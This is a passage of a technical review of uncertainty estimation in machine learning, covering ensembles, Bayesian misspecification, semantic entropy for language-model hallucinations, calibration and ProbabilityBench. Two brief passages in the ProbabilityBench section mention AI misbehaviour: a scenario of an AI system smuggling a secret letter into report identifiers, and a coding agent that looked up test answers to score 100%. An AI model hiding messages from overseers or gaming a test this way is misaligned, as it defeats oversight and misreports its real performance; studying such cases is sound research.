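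The model would do well on an overall calibration test, because its 95% interval, 0.33 ± 0.58, contains 96% of the outcomes. But all the misses lie at the two ends of the range, and the interval is just as wide at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right. The total uncertainty is about the right size on average but does not show where the error lies.

A model that could fit a different noise level at each x would do better. Its fitted noise would match the size of the errors, falling from 0.33 in the middle to zero at x = ±0.577, then rising to 0.67 at the ends. The total uncertainty would then be high where the errors are large, although the model would wrongly attribute them to noise. This requires errors on the training examples to learn from, and a large network that fits those examples almost exactly leaves very few.

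### Bayesian posteriors under a wrong model

A Bayesian prior for the same example gives probability only to straight lines, so the posterior can only narrow around the best straight line. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the general behaviour of a misspecified model, one whose available functions exclude the true one. The posterior concentrates on the available function closest to the truth, and its spread does not include the distance between that function and the truth. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) likewise finds that the usual Bayesian measures capture epistemic uncertainty when the model is well specified.

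When a model is misspecified, its posterior can also have the wrong width. Lahlou and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that Bayesian intervals may then contain the best available value more or less often than they should. In the straight-line example, the usual formula gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.0052, but the fitted slope's standard deviation across samples of 10,000 points would be 0.0065. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the best slope only about 88% of the time.

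Lahlou and colleagues argue that neural networks can have this problem even though a large enough network can approximate almost any function, because training does not reach every function the network could represent. The prior, limited computation, early stopping and the biases of the training algorithm all restrict which functions it reaches, especially when data are scarce.

### What the ensemble leaves out

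Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, and separate five sources of it:

- Approximation error arises when no function the model can represent is correct, as with the straight line.
- Estimation bias is the gap between the best function the model can represent and what training produces on average.
- Data uncertainty is the variation that would come from drawing a different training sample from the same source.
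- Procedural uncertainty is the variation that comes from random starting weights and the order of the examples.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data.

They consider estimation bias more important than approximation error for neural networks. Much of this bias comes from regularisation, the penalties and early stopping that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation lowers variance but raises bias, so it can make ensemble members agree more closely while increasing the part of the error that their disagreement cannot measure.

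They demonstrate this on artificial data where they know the truth:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise of standard deviation x²

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve swings up and down more than seven times, with very little noise. To the right of 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise is large. A good estimate would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

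An ensemble of ten networks systematically missed the curve on the left, estimated substantial noise where there was almost none, and showed little disagreement. As in the straight-line example, this happened because the variance that a network learns from its misses is, on average, the true noise plus the squared error of its predicted mean. When the researchers increased the training set from 50 points to 500, disagreement shrank but the noise estimate on the left stayed too high.

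To find out how much of the variance term the ensemble captured, Jiménez and colleagues built a "reference distribution". They drew 20 datasets from the known formula and trained ten networks with different random starts on each. Differences among networks trained on the same dataset measure procedural uncertainty, while differences in the networks' average prediction across the 20 datasets measure data uncertainty.

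With 100 training points, the ensemble's average variance was 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the reference distribution. With 500 points, it was 0.004, compared with 0.013. The ensemble came much closer to the reference when the researchers left variation between datasets out of the reference. This makes sense because all the members train on the same data, so their disagreement does not reflect how predictions would change with a different sample. Training each member on a random 60% of the data did not eliminate the gap.

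The bias was larger than the ensemble's reported variances suggest. The ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147 with 100 points and 0.100 with 500, while the variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.06.

Jiménez and colleagues tested how much variance an ensemble captures in real data, using records of 1.2 million New York taxi journeys. They could not draw new datasets, so they divided the records into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the journey time. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from randomness in training. An ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, about two thirds of the total, and most of what it missed was variation between datasets. Disagreement within an ensemble does not capture even part of the bias.

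For safety-critical uses, they advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods. The lower-bound reading suits ensembles better than some other methods. In their results with 100 training points, the Laplace method and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which both approximate a Bayesian posterior, gave variances of 4.2 and 2.1, far above the reference variance of 0.041.

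An ensemble can also overstate uncertainty. Young proves this for linear models with more weights than training examples, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. Each member keeps part of its random starting weights because training does not change that part. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the training data are the same. In a test with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of ensembles matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

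Young also shows that training can remove disagreement that should be there. He uses the two-location world from his earlier proof, but labels at the second location now match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. To represent the uncertainty about the bit correctly, half the ensemble's members would have to predict 90/10 and half 10/90. But a network without access to the bit scores best by predicting 50/50, and with enough training every member learns to do this. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement measured by mutual information fell from 0.33 bit early in training to 0.0005 bit, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bit.

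Unlike a confident error, this failure leaves the ensemble's averaged prediction at 50/50. The total entropy is still one bit, so a clerk would still get the envelope. Only the decomposition of that entropy is wrong, because it counts ignorance as noise, as it did with the word "kichwa".

### The collapse of disagreement in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can disagree less than smaller ones, even with little training data and even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and separate networks with dropout, varying the networks' width and the number of training examples. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew wider. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they found a dip, the "hole" of the title, for large networks with little data, where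 they had expected the highest values. Accuracy did not fall with size, so the larger networks were not simply failing to learn.

Another test used ensembles of ResNet-18, a standard image network. With fewer than about a thousand training images, epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement within the ensemble, rose as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it. Disagreement was about the same for right and wrong answers in the smallest training sets, so it could not help find errors. With large training sets, it was clearly higher for wrong answers.

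Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation that starts from a simple limit argument. Suppose half of all the networks that training might produce give one class 100%, and the other half give the other class 100%. Networks drawn singly have a mutual information of 1 bit. Now average the networks in groups, and treat each group as one model:

| Networks per group | Mutual information between groups |
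|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.5 bit |
| 10 | 0.08 bit |
| 100 | 0.007 bit |

As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches 50/50, so the groups come to agree. The networks inside each group still disagree as much as before, but averaging hides it. The total entropy stays at 1 bit, so as mutual information falls, expected entropy rises by the same amount, and that uncertainty is labeled "aleatoric".

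Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller networks, an implicit ensemble, because its layers add up the contributions of many units. Several wide networks would then agree for the same reason that large groups do.

The argument about explicit groups is a mathematical result, and Kirsch's experiments illustrate it. One experiment used 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first as 24 single models, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had not been trained on. Detection of these photographs also became slightly worse. Larger groups meant fewer groups, which by itself limits how much disagreement they can show. But disagreement also fell in a smaller experiment with a sine curve, which kept the number of groups at ten while increasing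 their size from one network to 64.

The evidence that wide networks are implicit ensembles is weaker. Kirsch took one very wide digit classifier and trained masks that switched off different parts of it, producing ten sub-networks. The training rewarded the sub-networks for classifying digits correctly and for differing from one another. Their mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained networks of the full width. This shows that a single network can contain sub-networks that disagree. But disagreement was likely because the training rewarded it, and Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. The sub-networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images as an ensemble than the original network was using its ordinary entropy.

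Detection did not always get worse when disagreement fell. When Kirsch repeated the digit experiment with networks of increasing width, mutual information fell but the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly. The scores can all fall and still keep their order, but a fixed alarm threshold may stop working because the scores no longer reach it. On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath found that the ranking did get worse. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data, so unfamiliar images tended to get lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones.

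Collapse also occurs in smaller networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports it in standard networks for linked data, such as molecules or citations between papers. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

Larger networks make fewer errors, so a fall in disagreement is a problem only if disagreement falls faster than the error it is supposed to reveal. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement and error in groups of similar language models. They divide the avoidable log loss into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is the loss removed by pooling the members' predictions, which depends on how much the members disagree. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling.

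Both parts of the avoidable error shrank as the models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total. In one family trained on web text, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 31% and the invisible error by about 42%. How fast disagreement's share grows is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, and under some estimates it grows only a little.

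The same study gives a reason to be wary of ensembles whose members share part of their training. Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers may train one model and let copies diverge late in the process. By the study's fitted formula, copies that share the first half of training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would show, and copies that share the first 90% lose about 82%. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when the copies differed only in the small add-on matrices used by LoRA, a common low-cost method. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between members. This increased disagreement but made each member less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit.

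### Uncertain weights, settled predictions

A network's weights can also be uncertain even when the data fully determine its predictions. Suppose two units in a network compute the same quantity h, and the output is a·h + b·h. If the data show that the output is 2h, they fix the sum a + b at 2 but not the individual weights, which could be 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 1.5. Swapping two units along with their connections also changes the list of weights without changing any prediction.

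In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) shows that for networks with one hidden layer, the posterior settles on a single function as the amount of data grows without limit, so the variance of the predictions tends to zero. The posterior over the weights stays spread out because many settings of the weights produce that function. In simulations with up to 16,384 training examples, predictions converged on the true function while the overall spread of the weights stayed about the same.

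This is the reverse of the straight-line case, where the model's uncertainty vanished and the error remained. The leftover uncertainty about weights is harmless to someone who uses only the predictions, but it matters for methods that work on the weights directly, such as choosing which weights to protect when a network learns a new task. It also means that different weights are no evidence that the members of an ensemble make different predictions, as the graph networks showed.

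### Choosing which data to collect

Mutual information has a stronger record for choosing which example to label next, and Kirsch cites theoretical and empirical support for this use. Its insensitivity to bias can even be an advantage here. The straight-line model has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.003 at x = 0, and another label there would hardly change the line. Choosing points by total error would keep adding labels that cannot help.

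Lahlou and colleagues object that a neural network, unlike a straight line, can become less biased in a region when it is trained on more examples from there. A learner that ignores bias may therefore neglect the places where data would help most. They illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that works with a distribution over whole functions. Its training points left a gap in the middle, where its reported uncertainty was much too small to cover the true curve. A learner guided by that uncertainty would have had little reason to explore the gap.

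Young adds that an observation can be informative about the model but useless for the prediction someone needs, so the best observation is one that informs that prediction. In a construction related to the two-location world, more examples from the familiar region slightly increase the uncertainty. An automated system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data can therefore waste its whole budget.

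### Learning to predict the error

To see bias, a method needs information about outcomes that the model did not train on. Lahlou and colleagues use such outcomes to train a second model, in four steps:

1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and record its error on each.
3. Train a second model to predict the size of the error from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, and use what remains as the epistemic uncertainty.

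For the straight line, the recorded squared errors would be about 0.11 at x = 0, zero at x = 0.577 and 0.44 at x = 1. A flexible second model could learn this pattern and predict where the line is wrong, which neither the posterior nor an ensemble of lines could do.

The examples in step 2 must be new to the main model, because errors on training data are usually too small. There must be enough of them, and they must include the kinds of input for which the user wants a warning. The second model must also be one that can represent the pattern of errors. Another straight line would fit these errors with a constant 0.089, which would not show where they occur.

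Step 4 requires separate information about the noise. Laboratories can estimate the noise from the variation between repeated measurements, and sometimes the process is known to have none. Without this information, the predicted error includes noise, so it is only an upper bound on the epistemic part. That may be enough to rank inputs if the noise is similar for all of them.

A system that collects data as it goes does not need a separate held-out set, because each new example can test the main model before the model trains on it. But the main model keeps changing, so errors recorded for an old version may not apply to the new one. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs, including how densely the training data cover the region around an example and how much an ensemble disagrees there. They found that the original input alone was not enough. The predictor can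 thus still use disagreement, and it learns from the recorded errors how much weight to give it.

A two-class classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss. If it gives an answer 90% probability, the implied expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that a learned error predictor can do substantially better than this estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the predictor can identify.

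In the earlier example, the machine reads the rare envelopes with 90% confidence but is right only 30% of the time, so its average squared error on them is 0.57, not the 0.09 expected if its confidence were accurate. An error predictor that can recognise these envelopes will learn to predict 0.57. But recognising them would also let the post office correct the machine's confidence on them to 30%. Predicting errors is therefore about as hard as finding the groups on which the model is miscalibrated. In experiments, Gollakota and colleagues found that error predictors gained most on the models and groups with the worst calibration.

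An error predictor is more likely to work if it has information that the main model lacks. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays may have its patients' medical histories, which the program never received. In the post office, the error predictor could use the country on the postmark, even if the reading machine receives only the handwriting. The post office would still need some foreign letters whose correct destinations it knows, because a record of domestic letters contains no errors caused by a long upstroke on a 1.

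## Does entropy show when a language model is wrong?

A classifier's entropy is a sum over a fixed list of labels. A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so its entropy depends on which texts count as the same answer.

### Probabilities over text

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the network produces a predictive distribution over its whole vocabulary, as the digit reader does over ten digits. The entropy of that distribution is the token entropy, and its average over all the steps is a simple uncertainty score for the answer.

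Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote gives the probability of the whole answer s to a question x:

P(s | x) = Πᵢ P(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with length even if the model is fairly sure of every token. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, and twenty give 12%. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compensate by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. They see some empirical success for this step but little theoretical justification.

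Paraphrases cause a bigger problem, because entropy over wordings rises both when a model varies its phrasing and when it is unsure of the answer. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, uses four wordings equally often, and all four name Paris. The entropy is 2 bits. Asked about a country that rarely appeared in its training data, the same model might use one fixed wording and name four cities equally often, which also gives 2 bits.

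Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of one answer having several wordings, because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected calibration if the models had not been shown the options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would then split the probability of one correct answer.

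### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, puts paraphrases together before measuring the spread:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
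3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy over the groups.

In a simpler version, which works without access to token probabilities, the share of samples in each group serves as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. Suppose that seven of ten answers name one city, two name a second and one names a third. The semantic entropy is

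−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits

with the terms rounded. If the wording differs every time, an entropy over wordings cannot tell this case from complete agreement:

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings, one meaning | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Ten wordings, meanings split 7/2/1 | 3.32 bits | 1.16 bits |
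| The same sentence ten times | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy is calculated without using the correct answer, so it is 0 whether ten answers all agree on Paris or all agree on Lyon.

Ten samples can also agree by luck. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the probability, all ten samples will have that meaning 35% of the time, so the measured entropy can be zero when the actual entropy is about half a bit. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, which makes rare alternatives even less likely to appear.

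Mutual entailment is sometimes too strict a test. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

### How many errors semantic entropy finds

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception, and say the method does not help with these.

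The tests of semantic entropy covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for ranking wrong answers above right ones. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, and a third method, introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, reached 0.698. That method shows the model several of its own answers and uses the probability the model gives to one of them being true.

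This test counted all errors, including the consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so 0.790 understates how well it detects arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that a large share of the errors were arbitrary, because a trained detector that could in principle recognise both kinds did worse (0.687). That does not necessarily follow, because the detector was a simple logistic regression with 400 training questions per dataset and may just have been weak.

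Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies can differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, split them into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. False claims tended to have higher entropy. The method had a higher AUROC than two forms of self-checking, although one of them did slightly better once the system withheld the least certain 20% of claims.

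Later results suggest that semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy depends on the test. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared 16 uncertainty measures in *Why Don't You Know?*, using questions with a single right answer. They scored each measure by how much accuracy improves as the most uncertain answers are withheld, on a scale where 0 is random withholding and 1 is a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy scored 0.589, and entropy over wordings scored 0.587, or 0.561 with the adjustment for length. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for complete sentences, which can be paraphrased in many ways. Grouping by meaning should matter less where answers are short.

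### Base models are calibrated over meanings

A good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Calibration would mean that when seven of ten samples share a meaning, that meaning is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in dozens of models, across more than 650 experiments, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was right.

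The answer was yes for nearly all base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next token of existing text. This held for trivia, hard factual questions and two collections of mathematics problems, as long as the model answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration was unrelated to accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the many questions it gets wrong.

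Nothing in next-token training compares meanings with outcomes, so this needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues start from a model that puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Scaling down every wording of that meaning until the total is 60%, and scaling up the rest, would lower the log loss by an average of

0.6 log₂ (0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 log₂ (0.4 / 0.3) = 0.03 bit per question.

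Training rewards any such saving. The full argument has three steps, which differ in strength:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. Pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is an assumption, and existing proofs support only a weaker version.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the network can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It writes token by token, so making "Paris" answers less likely means changing the probabilities from the first word on. They prove that a small addition to the network can do this if the predictions are available, which falls short of proving that training would find it.

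The third step requires the network to predict only its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

Calibration fails in two settings, as the theory allows. One is written reasoning, where a model works through a problem in steps and cannot predict its final answer at the outset. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. If the most common answer were always right and appeared in 60% of the samples on every question, the calibration error would be 0.40.

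Training on something other than log loss can also make a model miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, which also uses log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of answers with one marked as better, was clearly miscalibrated. Across all the models they tested, those with this kind of post-training were typically overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a single temperature adjustment largely restored a post-trained model's calibration on several tests, but those tests had fixed answer options.

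Even for a calibrated base model, agreement among sampled answers indicates how likely they are to be right only on average over a set of questions. For questions that invite a popular misconception, it may greatly overstate the chance that the answer is right.

### Questions with several right answers

"Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two correct answers. A model that answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half has a semantic entropy of 1 bit and is always right. If a model chooses evenly among N correct answers, its entropy is log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits for sixteen answers. When asked to name a desert animal, a model that has learned only one will name it every time and have zero entropy, while a model that has learned more of them will have higher entropy.

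The question comes from the dataset of Goloburda and colleagues, who built 539 sets of three related questions. The first in each set has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several. The third leaves out something essential, so that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. They tested five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, and scored each uncertainty measure on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before:

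| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures got worse when ignorance was no longer the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy's score fell by about a quarter on questions with several right answers. Correct answers to these questions had higher uncertainty than correct answers to single-answer questions, so their uncertainty scores overlapped more with those of errors. Stated confidence fell the most on average, but it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 and collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B.

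Grouping answers by meaning cannot solve this problem, because the two sets of answers differ in meaning. A user would need to know beforehand that the question has several answers, and then check whether each sampled answer is acceptable.

### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity sometimes raises entropy too. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be about anagrams or dyslexia. If the model's sampled answers are split between the two readings, the semantic entropy is high.

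But a model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time. Asked "Who won the final in 2018?", it could assume football and answer "France" in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero, although the person asking may have meant tennis. Goloburda and colleagues found this pattern in their third type of question. The models almost never asked for clarification, and in the model whose scores the paper plots, answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear ones. The scoring was strict, since it counted any answer other than a request for clarification as an error. The tests did not include models that reason at length before answering.

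The two effects largely cancel, so entropy barely distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was 0.54 on a dataset built around ambiguous queries, 0.56 on ordinary trivia and 0.50 (chance) on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

Ambiguity also weakens the link between entropy and error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that errors on clear questions were rare when semantic entropy was low and common when it was high, but the error rate on ambiguous questions was similar whether entropy was low or high. This affects standard tests too, since about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a popular trivia collection, are underspecified. Training separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions improved the withholding scores of some uncertainty measures by more than 10 points on a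 100-point scale.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain theoretically why uncertainty measures work on questions without ambiguity and fail on the rest. A small example shows the difficulty. The third column gives the extra log loss, the part that a forecaster who knew the true frequencies would avoid:

| True frequencies of two answers | Model's distribution | Extra log loss | Entropy |
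|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 99/1 | 0.01 bit | 0.08 bit |
| 100/0 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50/50 | 99/1 | 2.33 bits | 0.08 bit |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 1 bit |

The model with the higher entropy is further from the truth when there is one true answer, but closer to it when two answers are equally valid. In the second case, only the model with 0.08 bit of entropy still has something to learn. Even with one true answer, a model can have low entropy and a large loss if it puts 99% of its probability on the wrong answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise the proof as showing that measures based on agreement between samples or between models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only if aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

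Tomov and colleagues tested this on two sets of real, ambiguous questions, which they assembled with the true distribution of answers to each. Existing uncertainty measures did little better than chance.

### Refusals and invented citations

A model trained to say "I don't know" uses it as a stock phrase, with little uncertainty about each token. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, point out that such refusals have the same low token entropy as confident correct answers. Semantic entropy is also zero for ten refusals, because they share one meaning. A system that uses low entropy as a sign of knowledge would therefore have to set refusals aside. Mason and Anand expect the problem to grow as developers train models to decline more of the questions they cannot answer.

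The paper's own experiment used 200 questions and four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had known answers, and the rest asked about people, diseases or papers that do not exist, or about things nobody could know, such as future events. Token entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.757. This score measures how well entropy distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, which is related to distinguishing right from wrong responses but is not the same. For example, a refusal is the correct response to a question about an invented disease.

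Mason and Anand also tested entropy as a way of choosing which responses to check. Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% with the highest entropy, and replacing any fabrication with an abstention, raised this to 90.2%. Checking the longest 30% instead gave 87.6%, and checking a random 30% would have given at most about 83%. Choosing by length therefore gave most of the improvement over random checking that entropy did.

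Mason and Anand report that the signal reversed for citation requests, with invented references having lower entropy than real ones, though they give no separate figure for the size of the effect. They attribute this to a plausible author, year and title being easy to generate, while a real reference depends on specific details that the model may only partly retain. A filter based on entropy would therefore pass invented references and flag real ones. As a remedy, they tried looking up the cited sources. Adding this step raised the share of acceptable responses from 90.2% to 91.8% when up to 30% of responses could be checked, but lowered it slightly when the limit was 10%.

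### A test with known probabilities

With real questions, a tester sees only one outcome per case, not the probability behind it. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented worlds so that this probability can be calculated. In each world, a program draws a complete set of facts, and a fixed rule determines the outcome from them. A memo in plain English then reveals some of the facts. The exact probability that a perfect reader would give for a positive outcome is the total probability of the fact sets that fit the memo and produce that outcome, divided by the total probability of all the fact sets that fit the memo.

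One world concerns an AI system suspected of leaking a secret letter. Each report it files has a random 16-letter identifier. In half of the cases the system replaces one letter of the identifier with the secret, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo reveals only that the secret lies between a and h, and the letter at the relevant position is a b. If the system leaked the secret, that letter was certain to fall between a and h. If it did not, the chance was 8 in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

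1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 = 76.5%.

A perfect reader of this memo has an entropy of 0.79 bit and is wrong about 23.5% of such cases, yet has nothing left to learn from the text. The other two worlds concern whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts. Each world has three versions that hide progressively more:

| World | Lowest possible error rate | Average entropy of the true probabilities |
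|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4%, 9.1%, 10.9% | 0.17, 0.28, 0.36 bit |
| Secret letter | 1.9%, 7.4%, 14.5% | 0.12, 0.32, 0.49 bit |
| Company default | 2.6%, 10.8%, 16.7% | 0.13, 0.31, 0.54 bit |

The memos do not explain the rules, so models have to work them out from other memos with their outcomes, while ignoring irrelevant details such as the number of figures in a manuscript. Dai and colleagues then score each stated probability by its extra log loss over the true probability, which does not require observed outcomes.

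The comparison covered 16 models on the middle version of each world, with 25 solved examples per case. Eight were decision models, which like Jev return probabilities for fixed labels, and eight were generative models that wrote the probability in their reply. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. Among the cheaper models, decision models generally did best, and more expensive models did not reliably give more accurate probabilities.

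A second comparison varied the number of solved examples. These are the peer-review results for Jev and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, converted to bits:

| Forecaster | Extra log loss, no examples | Extra log loss, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The true probabilities have an average entropy of 0.28 bit in this version, so even at its best each model lost about as much through errors in its own probabilities as through the information missing from the memo. Journals accept 24.1% of papers in this world, and the published figures imply that a forecaster who stated 24.1% every time would have an extra loss of 0.52 bit. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than that. More examples did help both models in the company world, and Luna's results varied a good deal between runs.

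Knowing the true probabilities also reveals faults in the usual tests. In one trial, a coding agent with access to the test answers wrote a program that looked them up and scored 100% on company defaults. Scored against the true probabilities, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% that a perfect reader would achieve on those cases. Dai and colleagues also applied a standard estimator of calibration error across subgroups to the true probabilities. The estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, although the actual error was zero.

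ProbabilityBench shows that current models' probabilities can be far off even when a correct value exists and the text contains everything needed to apply the rule. It tests the probabilities that models report, which for the generative models means their stated confidence. It does not test whether the spread of their sampled answers would be closer to the correct values, which would require sampling yes-or-no answers to each memo repeatedly.

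## When is a language model both certain and wrong?

Low entropy means a language model would give much the same answer if asked again, and this can happen for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training text. It may answer correctly when a prompt is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another way. It may have written something false a few sentences earlier, which makes further falsehoods likely. Or the last stages of its training may have moved nearly all the probability to an answer that was only slightly more likely than the others.

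### Falsehoods learned as fact

Next-token training teaches a model to match its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 95 of every 100 training passages on some question repeat a popular misconception. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 95%, which leaves an entropy of only 0.29 bit. More text of the same kind would not change this. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites earlier tests in which larger models did worse on questions that invite misconceptions, because they imitated those misconceptions.

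It is hard to tell a learned falsehood from an error that hides a right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, try to do so by asking again. They put each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds information. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never admits to being unsure, they call it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that another random seed might have avoided.)

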